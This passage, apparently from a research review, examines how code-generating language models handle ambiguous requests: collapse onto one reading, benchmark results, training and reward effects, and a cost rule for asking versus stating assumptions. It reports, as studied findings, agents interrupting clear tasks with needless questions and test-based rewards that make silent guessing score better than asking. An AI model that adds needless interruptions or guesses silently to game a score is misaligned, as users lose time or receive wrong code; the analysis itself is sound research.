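Drawing more programs reduces detrimental collapse, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4.1-mini on the tasks in their original wording, Richter and Papadakis report these rates:

| Programs per task | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1% | 12.1% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| 25 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 26.4% |

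With one program per task, there is no other program to compare it with, so the first row counts every failure. Going from ten programs to 25 removed 2.6 percentage points on MBPP and nothing on HumanEval, and cost two and a half times as much. The cost was still low for this small model, at $3.59 for all the MBPP tasks. Valentin and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o on MBPP. Going from ten programs per task to fifty raised the share of faulty tasks they could detect from 72% to 81%, and the cost from about $9 to $44.

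Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, affects the result at no extra cost. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3% on MBPP and from 38.5% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. Most of the improvement on MBPP came between 0.2 and 0.6. A user who wants to see a model's other readings is therefore better off avoiding very low temperatures, where the programs agree partly because of the setting.

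A new request doesn't come with a benchmark's tests, so a model usually has to generate the inputs as well. Richter and Papadakis repeated the clustering for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a thousand generated inputs per task. Detrimental collapse rose slightly on most of the altered benchmarks, by up to 14%, because the generated inputs separated fewer of the wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench it fell by about half.

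### Collapse in simulated conversations

Collapse matters most for systems that use disagreement between programs to decide whether to ask the user a question. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a system with GPT-4.1-mini. The model sampled up to ten programs and asked a question if they formed more than one cluster. A second language model, which was given the intended behaviour, answered as the user. The system added the answer to the request and sampled new programs, repeating this until they all fell into one cluster. Conversations took between zero and nine rounds.

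| Altered benchmark | Solved by one program, no questions | Solved at the end of the conversation | Wrong, and no question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 71.4% | 82.9% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 31.9% |

Asking questions helped on the ambiguous tasks, and most of the gain came in the first round. But the model solves about 76% of the MBPP tasks in their original wording, so the conversations recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to ambiguous wording. In nearly a quarter of the ambiguous tasks, the system asked nothing because its ten programs agreed, and it returned a wrong program.

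Richter and Papadakis also report that detrimental collapse grows during the conversation, from 23.0% of ambiguous tasks at the start to 37.3% after one question and 48.7% at the end. This increase is largely a result of how the system works, rather than a sign that the questions made matters worse. A conversation ends when all programs agree, so every task still unsolved at the end is a case of detrimental collapse by definition. The system solved 51.3% of the tasks, and the other 48.7% make up the final figure.

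Some of those conversations did go wrong because of the questions. The model can only generate questions about differences among its own programs. If two programs are both based on a misreading of the request and differ in how they handle an empty list, the question will be about empty lists. If all the programs for the two-word request are anagram checkers, the model might generate a question about whether capitals matter and none about repeated letters.

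### Divergence in the Orchid benchmark

Yang and colleagues built Orchid to measure the opposite effect, in which unclear wording makes a model's programs differ more from one another. The benchmark has 1,304 tasks, each with an original description and four ambiguous variants (lexical, syntactic, semantic and vague). HumanEval supplied 164 of the tasks, and BigCodeBench, whose problems require calls to many different software libraries, supplied the other 1,140. Yang and colleagues tested six models released between March 2023 and January 2025: GPT-4, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, CodeLlama-34B and Qwen-2.5-Coder. Each model wrote five programs per description.

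Ambiguity lowered pass@1 by 7.22 percentage points on average. Much of that drop came from GPT-4's results on the BigCodeBench tasks, where it lost between 27 and 32 points on every type of ambiguity, from starting scores of about 45% to 48%. Without those eight results, the average loss over the other 64 comparisons in the paper is about 4.4 points, and in four of them the ambiguous wording gave a slightly better score. Some other feature of the BigCodeBench runs may be partly responsible for GPT-4's losses, because four different kinds of rewording are unlikely to do almost equal damage, and GPT-4 lost only 4 to 13 points on the HumanEval tasks. Yang and colleagues take the losses as evidence that strong models can be fragile.

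To measure divergence, Yang and colleagues took all pairs among the five programs and counted those that differed in their results on at least one test. They call the share of such pairs the conflict rate. (For the invented 7-to-3 split it would be 21 pairs out of 45, or 47%.) On the HumanEval tasks the average rate rose for every model they report:

| Model | Original wording | Ambiguous wording |
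|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 24.0% | 38.6% |

For a single HumanEval task, GPT-4's five programs behaved in up to five different ways. Programs from different models disagreed even more often, in 36% of pairs on the ambiguous HumanEval tasks and 57% on the first group of BigCodeBench tasks. With the original wording, they already disagreed in 31% and 51% of pairs, so most of this disagreement has causes other than the inserted ambiguity.

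A reading that one model never produces may be another model's usual choice. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* builds on this idea by clustering programs from several models together. Someone who gets ten anagram checkers from one model could give the same sentence to a second model before concluding that the request is clear.

### Asking models whether a request is ambiguous

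Sampling would be unnecessary if models could recognize ambiguous requests when asked. Yang and colleagues gave each model the original and ambiguous descriptions and asked it to say whether each one was ambiguous and explain its answer, without writing code. GPT-4 graded the replies against reference notes, and its grades matched human judgment in 96% of a sample of 50.

The models flagged most of the ambiguous descriptions, but only about half of the descriptions they flagged were ambiguous variants. Each comparison contains as many originals as variants, so a model that called everything ambiguous would also be right half the time. Claude 3.5 came close to doing that on the HumanEval tasks. It flagged 94% to 99% of the variants, depending on the type, and the published precision implies that it also flagged about 94% of the originals. A few of these false alarms may have been justified.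 Yang and colleagues treat the sentence about two words as clear, so a model that called its original wording ambiguous would have been marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, found the same weakness with a different measure. They asked seven models to sort 300 original and 300 altered task descriptions as clear or unclear, and scored the answers by a correlation that is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for guessing. The scores ran from −0.10 to 0.47. Most models were worse at identifying ambiguous descriptions than incomplete or contradictory ones.

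Orchid's grades also record whether each reply missed the problem, correctly suspected one without finding its source, identified the exact words responsible, or also listed the possible interpretations. Yang and colleagues conclude that models are poor at locating ambiguity, with rates that rarely exceed 23%. That figure excludes replies that also listed the interpretations, which got a higher grade. Including those replies, GPT-4 identified the ambiguous words in 52% of the semantic variants of HumanEval tasks, and Claude 3.5 in 67%. On syntactic ambiguity in the first BigCodeBench group, Claude 3.5 identified the words in only 25% of the variants, although it flagged 98% of them.

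### How divergence and collapse fit together

Orchid's results and those of Richter and Papadakis can both hold, though they seem to conflict, because they describe different features of the same distribution. A conflict rate is an average over tasks, while collapse is a property of a single task. The average can double even if most tasks show no disagreement.

Orchid's figures show this. Five programs form ten pairs. If one program differs from the other four, four of the ten pairs conflict, so any task with some disagreement has a conflict rate of at least 40%. DeepSeek-V3's average conflict rate on the ambiguous HumanEval variants was 17.5%, so its five programs differed on at most 44% of the variants and got the same test results on at least 56%. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 was consistent on at least 29% of the variants and Qwen-2.5-Coder on at least 45%.

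Richter and Papadakis found still more agreement. With five programs per task, their three models collapsed on 79% to 87% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks and 90% to 93% of the altered HumanEval tasks. We can't tell whether this is because their models are newer than most of those in Orchid, since the requests and settings also differed. The altered HumanEval tasks kept their sample inputs and outputs, which Yang and colleagues removed before rewriting, and the two experiments used different variants. Neither experiment tested a model released in 2026.

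If a model wrote ten programs to "check if two words have the same characters" and they split 7 to 3 between the two readings, that would show it can produce either one. Ten anagram checkers would show that the model strongly favors that reading, though the user may have meant the other.

### What inserted ambiguity leaves untested

Almost all of these measurements use requests that someone made unclear on purpose. Richter and Papadakis used altered MBPP tasks from Larbi and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rewrite the original descriptions according to written guidelines. Five researchers checked the results, rating 85% of the new descriptions as natural and finding the intended flaw in 93%. The team corrected the rest by hand. For Orchid, DeepSeek-V3 wrote, judged and explained the variants. People checked 1,312 of these one by one, which took more than 246 hours, but not the other 3,904.

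How much a model's score drops depends heavily on how the ambiguous request is written. On ambiguous versions of the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4's score fell by 39 percentage points in Larbi and colleagues' experiment and by at most 13 in Orchid. One of Larbi and colleagues' rewrites asks for the volume of a triangular prism by describing a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the model calculated the area of a triangle. That request is more a riddle than an example of two competing readings, and a user who wanted the volume of a prism would be unlikely to phrase it that way.

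An altered request is also tested against the behaviour of the original task, which may no longer be the most natural reading. Orchid's checkers required only that the original meaning remain plausible. If the new wording favours another meaning, a model that follows it will fail the tests every time, as would a careful programmer. Measurements of this kind can show that models settle on one reading without warning, but not how often that reading would surprise the person who made the request.

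They also don't show how often ordinary requests are ambiguous, or how much the surrounding conversation and code would help. Unaltered tasks are better evidence on this point, but there are few of them. Richter and Papadakis identified twelve flawed MBPP descriptions by hand and classed four of them, including MBPP/294, as ambiguous.

A model trained on a benchmark may recover the original meaning from an unclear description, which hides the effect of the ambiguity. Larbi and colleagues point out that rewording can also exaggerate the effect, because a model may do worse simply because the text no longer matches what it memorized. Similarly, a model that has memorized the published solution to HumanEval/54 may write ten letter-set functions from the bare sentence. Sampling it again with a new wording, such as "tell me whether these two strings contain the same characters", would help show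 whether it also favors that reading outside the benchmark.

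## Why a model answers without asking

A model that returns an anagram checker for our sentence, without asking a question or mentioning repeated letters, may have failed in one of three ways. It may have missed the letter-set reading, found it but judged it too unlikely to mention, or judged both readings likely and written the program anyway. Telling a model to list possible readings helps if it misses them, but not if it already finds them and guesses regardless.

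A model that writes a program without asking what the user meant may have had only one meaning available, or it may have had several and picked one. The program alone doesn't show which. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of vague coding requests, gives the example of a user who wants to "organize" some items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B, an older model from Meta, returned code that sorts the items by ID in ascending order.

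Researchers can judge what a model notices or doubts only from what it writes. For our sentence, these observations would separate the three failures (the percentages are invented):

| Failure | Asked to list the readings | Asked how likely each one is | Told to ask when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the letter-set reading | lists only anagrams, even after several attempts | gives no figure for letter sets | writes the anagram checker |
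| Finds it but treats it as unlikely | lists both | 97% anagrams, 3% letter sets | writes the anagram checker, unless the request mentions something like stencils |
| Doubts but answers | lists both | 60% anagrams, 40% letter sets | asks, or reports high doubt and still writes the checker |

A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate its doubt about the user's goal before each action in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A rating of 0 means there is exactly one correct solution, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the instructions require the model to ask a question. A model that gives a rating of 0.8 when the threshold is 0.5, but doesn't ask, has acted despite its doubt. A low rating is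 harder to interpret, because the model may have overlooked the other reading or dismissed it.

All these tests draw the model's attention to ambiguity. A model may list the letter-set reading only because someone asked for possible readings, so the list shows that the model can find that reading but not whether it considered it when writing the program.

### Recognizing an unclear request

Larbi and colleagues blame poor recognition. From the low correlations in their sorting experiment, they conclude that models, unlike people, can't react to a flawed description and produce code regardless. The measure they used, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

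MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of unclear and clear descriptions that the model labels correctly. FP is the number of clear descriptions it calls unclear, and FN is the number of unclear descriptions it calls clear. If there are equally many clear and unclear descriptions, and a model labels the same fraction *a* of each kind correctly, it scores 2*a* − 1. Under these assumptions, the best score, 0.47, corresponds to about 73% correct answers, and the worst, −0.10, to 45%, slightly worse than random guessing. GPT-4 and the two Qwen models did best.

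Larbi and colleagues also told the models that a description was unclear and asked whether it was ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. GPT-4 again scored highest, with 0.55 on the altered HumanEval tasks and 0.45 on the MBPP tasks. When the models had to explain what was wrong, they almost always pointed to something irrelevant, so even a correct label of "unclear" rarely meant that a model had identified the problem.

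These results support the view that models such as GPT-4 and CodeLlama, which date from 2023, often overlook flaws in a description. They don't show that a model would have asked a question if it had noticed the flaw, because the models classified descriptions in one experiment and wrote code in another. The contrast with people is also weaker than it sounds, because the five researchers who checked the altered descriptions knew which flaw to look for, and nobody gave human programmers the same classification task.

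### What newer models find when they look

Newer models can find many of the questions that they don't ask. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tested four models from 2025 and 2026 on ClarifyCodeBench, the benchmark of competition problems with deleted details. Each deletion has a matching question that the model needs to ask. The prompt offers a choice between asking one question and returning the code, and a model may ask up to five times. The paper reports percentages, which fit a total of 463 needed questions on 328 unclear tasks (the full benchmark has 690 on 419). The numbers of questions in this table follow from that total:

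| Model | Questions asked | Needed questions among them | Share of the 463 needed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 320 | 66 | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 177 | 74 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 329 | 147 | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 118 | 70 | 15% |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5 asked a similar number of needed questions. GPT-5-mini asked often, but mostly about the wrong things, which suggests that it has trouble identifying what information is missing. Most of GPT-5.5's questions were needed, but it asked rarely and went straight to code on at least 210 of the 328 unclear tasks. This suggests a high threshold for asking more than a failure to recognize that a request is unclear.

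A second experiment in the paper supports this. The researchers had the same four models list every clarifying question they could think of, over several rounds. After about four rounds, the lists contained most of the needed questions, along with many others. The researchers then removed questions that were irrelevant, already settled, or had no effect on the program's output. The filtered lists still contained half of the needed questions on average, but only about a fifth of the questions left on them were needed. So the models were able to come up with many of the questions they hadn't asked, though they may still have overlooked them when they were writing a program and hadn't been told to list questions.

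Something similar happens in larger programs. Fang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, 40 small changes to make in open-source Python projects, and asked it to explain each change briefly. Its replies described 70 decisions, but only three descriptions mentioned what the request had left open, and five mentioned an alternative. In runs with an added review step, the same model read the request and the finished changes without seeing its original explanation. Of the 262 decisions collected in these runs, 116 appeared only in the review, so the model could identify choices it had made without mentioning them. Not all of these were choices between readings of the request, since the count includes extra changes and postponed work. Asking for a brief explanation also makes omissions more likely.

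Extra reasoning before answering doesn't seem to close the gap. In the ClarifyCodeBench paper, Fang and colleagues found that it improved the models' code but barely improved their recognition of ambiguity. Recognition also fell sharply as the number of missing details in a task rose from one to three. The CONTRA experiments all used a low reasoning setting, so GPT-5.5 might ask somewhat more often at a higher one.

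### Training text

One proposed cause is that models repeat the solutions to familiar exercises, though this is among the hardest to test. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Suppose that nine out of ten passages like our sentence precede code that sorts the letters, and one precedes code that compares sets. A model that reproduces these proportions will begin the comparison with `sorted` 90% of the time.

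The temperature setting can then hide the rarer reading almost completely. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the share of `sorted` becomes

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8%

At a temperature of 0.2, the probability that the model writes an anagram checker exceeds 99.99%. An imbalance in the training text can therefore make a model write anagram checkers almost every time, even if it never compares the two readings.

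The nine-to-one ratio is invented, and nobody has counted how often programmers follow this phrase with each kind of code. A proper test would be to train two models on text that differs only in the number of anagram exercises, then compare how they respond to the request when it comes with no other context.

The available evidence concerns memory of particular tasks. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on HumanEval tasks that had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. CodeQwen1.5 Chat asked no questions but passed the tests on 47.6% of the tasks, more than any model that asked and received answers. It passed 47% of the tasks that lacked an essential detail. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the original tasks in training. If so, it interpreted the altered tasks from memory, before it could doubt what they meant. This makes it plausible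 that a model would also read an ambiguous request as a familiar type of exercise, but doesn't establish it, because remembering one task is different from favouring a common type of task.

Another possible cause is the examples used in instruction tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from requests paired with good responses. Wu and colleagues argue that developers assume these requests are precise and pair each one with code, so the model learns to produce code whatever the request. Their experiment tests part of this argument by adding examples in which the right response is a question.

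### Ratings of single replies

Many developers also train models on people's preferences between replies. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and a second model learns to predict these choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the second model assigns to the two replies. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. If raters prefer an immediate program to a question in most comparisons, programs get the higher scores and the model learns to ask less.

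How raters judge a clarifying question probably depends on how much of the conversation they see. If ten people send this request and seven want an anagram checker, writing one immediately satisfies those seven. Asking about repeated letters satisfies nobody at first, but one message later all ten can have the right program. A rater who sees only the first reply has to imagine that benefit. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), whose work Fang and colleagues cite, address this by simulating later turns and basing the preference labels on them.

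In one small study, people judged complete conversations. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, built a coding assistant that asks about unclear requests. Ten undergraduate research assistants compared 50 of its conversations with replies from a model that had answered immediately. They preferred the conversation with the question in 82% of cases for precision and focus, and in 66% for correctness. This is weak evidence that raters judge questions more favorably when they see the rest of the conversation. A language model played the user and supplied extra details in its answers, so the assistant that asked had more information to work with. The study also had no group that rated the first replies alone.

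The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, someone would have to train the same model twice, once on ratings of first replies and once on ratings of whole conversations, and compare how often each version asks for clarification when requests are equally unclear.

### Tests as a reward

Developers can also reward a model for programs that pass tests, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and a score determines which ones become more likely. Under this scoring, a question earns nothing. If p is the probability that the model picks the reading that the tests expect, and c the probability that its program for that reading is correct, then

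expected reward for a program = p × c
expected reward for a question = 0

Guessing scores higher on average than asking whenever the model has some chance of picking the intended reading and writing a correct program for it. Even with a hundred equally likely readings, a correct program for one chosen at random scores 0.01 on average, while a question scores zero. Pass@1 gives developers who want a high benchmark score the same reason to prefer a model that guesses.

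GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of replies to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model responds to the bare sentence from HumanEval/54 with six correct letter-set functions, three anagram functions and one question. The six correct functions score 1 and the other four replies score 0, so the average is 0.6. The question and the anagram functions fall equally far below that average, so training discourages asking as strongly as it discourages writing a wrong program.

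A fairer scheme would let the user answer the model's question and then test the final program. If the answer always settles the reading, asking earns c instead of p × c, an advantage of c(1 − p). That advantage is small if the model usually guesses correctly. With CONTRA's procedure for choosing questions, GPT-5.5 asked 170 of the needed questions instead of 70, but the share of tasks it solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. The difference is seven programs out of 328, which could be due to chance. Training a model on whether its final program passes would therefore reward asking only slightly more than guessing.

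The gain may be small because GPT-5.5 guessed many of the deleted details correctly from sample inputs and outputs, in which case answering without asking was often reasonable. It may also have remembered some of the original problems, or failed others because they were hard. Clarification has a clearer effect when the model gets all the missing answers at once. In the ClarifyCodeBench paper, Fang and colleagues report that this recovered most of the performance lost to the deletions.

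The scoring rule gives a model an incentive not to ask questions. The effect of this incentive on released models is uncertain, because these experiments don't vary the test reward while keeping the rest of the training fixed, and developers combine tests with other kinds of training.

### Instructions and product settings

Instructions and settings have the clearest experimental support, because one comparison changed them and kept the model the same. Fang and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code and in OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. Such a product, often called a harness, gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. The numbers of questions again follow from the published percentages:

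| | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked in total | 139 | 272 |
| Needed questions among them | 29 of 463 | 39 of 463 |
| Fully specified tasks with at least one question | 4 of 80 | 26 of 80 |

The same model asked almost twice as many questions in OpenHands and interrupted more than six times as many clear tasks, but it asked only ten more of the questions that were needed. The harness changed how readily the model asked much more than how well it chose its questions. The comparison doesn't show which part of the harness caused the difference. It could be the wording of the instructions, the available tools or the way each product handles a question.

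A model can miss needed questions even when it has permission to ask. Although the ClarifyCodeBench prompt tells the model to ask if it identifies an ambiguity, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the needed questions. Adding a second agent to check each decision raised this to 20%, but only 34% of the questions it asked were needed, down from 59%.

Wu and colleagues tried similar changes on older models. They put one to five sample exchanges in the prompt, some with questions and some with code, and in other runs told the model to reason step by step. CodeLlama asked more questions with a few examples, fewer as more were added, and none with step-by-step reasoning. For DeepSeek Coder, step-by-step reasoning worked better than any number of examples. Both methods worked far less well than training the model.

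### Training a model to ask

Wu and colleagues' paper, now titled *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?*, trains DeepSeek Coder, a model with about seven billion parameters, on unclear problems paired with questions. They started from the 10,000 programming problems in APPS, a public collection. Google's Gemini rewrote the problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, about 10,000 of each kind, and wrote suitable questions after seeing both the original and the altered text. The resulting 29,896 examples each have a problem p and a question a, and training minimizes

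L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, p)

where aₜ is the t-th piece of the question. The loss L falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the example question. One version of the model also learned to predict the problem text, and another learned only from the question.

| | DeepSeek Coder | ClarifyCoder, problem and question | ClarifyCoder, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear tasks: asks a question | 24.1% | 57.4% | 63.6% |
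| Unclear tasks: asks a good question | 21.3% | 47.7% | 51.9% |
| Unclear tasks: passes the tests after any answers | 42.0% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| Original HumanEval tasks: passes the tests | 73.6% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

The models asked far more often, and a language model judged most of their questions good. But after receiving answers, they passed fewer tests than the untrained model. On the purely ambiguous tasks, the version trained only on questions asked about four times as often as DeepSeek Coder (63% against 15%) and passed half as often (24% against 48%). Wu and colleagues say that coding ability held up, but this is true only of the original tasks. The drop may have occurred because every training example ended with a question, so the model had no practice in using the answer.

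ClarifyCoder's training examples contained no clear tasks, so it is important to know how often the model asks about clear tasks, but that figure is missing. If the prompt for the original HumanEval tasks also allowed questions, the model's pass rates imply that it asked needless ones on at most about 27% of those tasks, because a question would have failed the tests. Mixing ordinary coding examples into the training data might reduce needless questions. When unclear problems made up only a fifth of the training data (2,191 examples), the model still asked on 43% of the unclear tasks.

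Darji and Lutellier's coding assistant uses one model to decide whether to ask a question and another to write the code. A small language model called DistilBERT first rates how clear the request is on a four-point scale. If the request seems unclear, a version of Google's Gemma-3-1B trained for the task writes one or more questions. DistilBERT then rates the request again together with the user's answer, and this repeats until the request is clear enough or the process reaches a limit. An ordinary Gemma model then writes the code. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated the 4,161 rated requests and 9,969 pairs of requests and questions used for training.

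The clarity ratings had 73% accuracy and 73% precision. If that precision applies to the requests rated unclear, about one in four of them needed no question. Darji and Lutellier consider such questions a small burden, but they didn't test how users react to them, and the assistant took 133 seconds on average to write its questions. Student raters compared the trained model's questions with those of an untrained Gemma on 100 requests. They preferred the trained model's questions in 68% of cases for precision and focus, and in 45% for how well they fitted the task. All 100 requests were deliberately unclear, so the ratings don't show when the assistant should answer without asking.

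Both projects show that training can change how often a model asks and what it asks, but not why the original models asked so little. A model trained to ask questions will ask more whatever made it ask so little before, whether instruction examples, preference ratings or test rewards.

### Rewarding good questions

Reinforcement learning can encourage a model to ask clarifying questions if the reward depends on their quality. *SpeakRL* (2025) does this for general conversation, using GRPO and a language model that grades each question. The grader is either Claude Sonnet 4 or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen is also the model being trained, so when it is the grader, it grades its own questions.

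Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, apply the method to software problems. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they call CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent. It first learned from 3,000 examples and then by GRPO on 1,000 further problem reports. They decided against using the agent's success as the reward, because every attempt would require a full run of up to 30 steps and the result wouldn't show which question had helped. Instead, they average four scores:

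r = ¼ (r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance)

The scores fall if a question asks for something already in the report, resembles other questions, or requires information the user is unlikely to have. The fourth score gives more weight to the types of information that helped the agent most in an earlier experiment, especially error messages. Later checks count only if the model passes the earlier ones, so it can't earn points for questions the report already answers.

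They tested CLARITI on 250 problem reports from which GPT-5 had removed information. GPT-5 also answered the questions, with access to the full report.

| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after learning from examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
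| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, full training | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so the main difference is that it asked fewer questions. As with ClarifyCoder, learning from examples made the model ask questions but hardly helped the agent. The large gain came from the reward, and almost disappeared when Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the score for answerability. This is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to ask more useful questions. The experiment did not test whether the agent would stop and ask on its own, because the questioner always had a turn before the agent started work.

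Still, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were about information that was in the full report but not in the shortened one, roughly the same share as for GPT-5. CLARITI sometimes asked nothing, as with one problem in the plotting library Matplotlib, for which GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer. The test doesn't show whether CLARITI would also ask nothing when a report is complete, because every report it used had information missing.

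## Deciding whether to ask, state an assumption or go ahead

A model that can write a good question still has to decide whether the answer is worth interrupting the user. Given the two readings of "check if two words have the same characters", it can ask which one the user meant, choose one and state it, supply both, or choose one without saying so.

### Four kinds of reply

A model that asks first replies with only a question, such as "Must each letter occur the same number of times in both words?" It sends the code in its next message, after the user answers.

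A model that states its assumption sends a program, such as `sorted(s0) == sorted(s1)`, with a note: "I assumed that repeated letters count, as in anagrams. If they shouldn't, you can change `sorted` to `set` on both sides." The guess may still be wrong, but the user can notice that without testing the code and knows how to fix it.

A model can also cover both readings, with two functions or with one function and an extra parameter:

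```python
def same_chars(s0, s1, count_repeats=True):
    key = sorted if count_repeats else set
    return key(s0) == key(s1)
```

Anyone who calls this function with only two words gets the anagram check, so the default is still a guess about which check they want. Without a default, every caller has to choose, which is safer but more tedious.

If the model goes ahead without comment, its reply contains only the one-line function. This reply is the quickest to read, but it doesn't show that the model chose between two interpretations.

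### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the model's preferred reading is wrong, W the cost of a wrong program and q the cost of a question, both in minutes of the user's time. If the answer to the question settles the matter, asking is better than guessing silently when

p × W > q

Suppose a wrong program wastes 10 minutes of the user's time and a question takes 1 minute. (Both times are invented.) With a 20% chance of error, a silent guess wastes 2 minutes on average, so the model should ask. With a 5% chance, it wastes half a minute on average, so the model should go ahead. The break-even chance of error is q/W, the time a question takes divided by the time a wrong program wastes, which is 10% in this example.

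A stated assumption takes time to read but reduces the time lost to an error. If the note takes r minutes to read and a wrong program with a note wastes w minutes, the average time lost is r + p × w, where p is the chance of error. With r = 0.1, w = 2 and a 20% chance of error, that is 0.5 minutes, half the time lost by asking. The table also includes a reply with both versions, assuming the user needs 0.6 minutes to read them and pick one.

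| Chance of a wrong reading | Silent choice | Stated assumption | Both versions | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

With these figures, stating the assumption is better than saying nothing when p is above 1.25%, and asking is better than stating it only when p is above 45%. A model that knows the true probabilities of two readings and picks the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so asking is rarely the best choice for this function. Asking makes more sense in larger jobs, where building two versions takes a lot of work and a note at the end comes too late to prevent wasted effort.

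The low cost of a stated assumption also depends on the user reading it. If the user notices a wrong assumption with probability s and otherwise pays the full 10 minutes, the average cost at p = 20% is

0.1 + 0.2 × (2s + 10(1 − s)) = 2.1 − 1.6s

This is below 1 only if s is above about 69%. Asking is better for a user who copies the code and skips the text around it.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, the benefit of learning something before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

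### When the model is sure of the wrong reading

Every figure in the table depends on p, which the model has to estimate. Suppose a model estimates a 1% chance that the user wants the letter-set reading. The expected loss is then 0.1 minutes if it writes an anagram checker without comment, 0.12 if it states its assumption and 1 if it asks, so it correctly applies the rule and says nothing. If 30% of users actually want letter sets, saying nothing loses 3 minutes on average, while stating the assumption would have lost 0.7.

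Sampling more programs may not reveal the mistake, because all of them can follow the same wrong reading, a problem called semantic collapse. Similar failures occur in larger tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,600 failed attempts by coding agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools. In one common pattern, the agent held a confident wrong belief and never detected a gap. In another, the agent detected a lot of uncertainty but still made the error. The cost rule can help only with the second pattern.

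One remedy is to make the model look for reasons to doubt before it estimates anything. The household-task prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the model consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option, and requires it to ask above a set threshold. The prompt's scale measures how much the goal leaves open, so the 10% from the example can't be used directly as the threshold. A cruder remedy, which doesn't depend on the estimate, is for the model to always state how it reads words such as "same", "similar" and "duplicate", even when it is confident. This takes the user a few seconds each time.

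### The case for going ahead, and the case for asking

Most errors in a one-line function are quick to fix. A user who expected "loop" and "plop" to match sends one more message and gets a corrected program. A model that asks whenever p is 5% asks twenty questions for every error it prevents, so with the invented figures, users spend 20 minutes to save 10. Questions can also disrupt work beyond the time it takes to answer them. Gulati and colleagues cite studies of office work and computer use in which the outcome of a task depended on when an interruption came, and people needed time to recover from badly timed ones. Trinh and colleagues, who built their benchmark because agents ask too little, agree that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. *ClarEval* argues that ten vague questions are less useful than one precise question.

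On the other side, 10 minutes is a fair estimate only for errors that users notice quickly. Tests without repeated letters miss the mistake, so it may come to light only after other code depends on it. Suppose that 95% of wrong programs cost 10 minutes and the other 5% go unnoticed until they cost ten hours. The average cost is then

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 600 = 39.5 minutes

The break-even chance of error falls from 10% to about 2.5%, so a 5% chance now justifies a question. A few serious errors can therefore outweigh many minor ones. Nobody has measured how the harm from misread requests is distributed, so neither side can settle the argument with data. For a small function, though, stating an assumption answers most of both objections, because the user doesn't have to wait and can see the choice before the code is used elsewhere.

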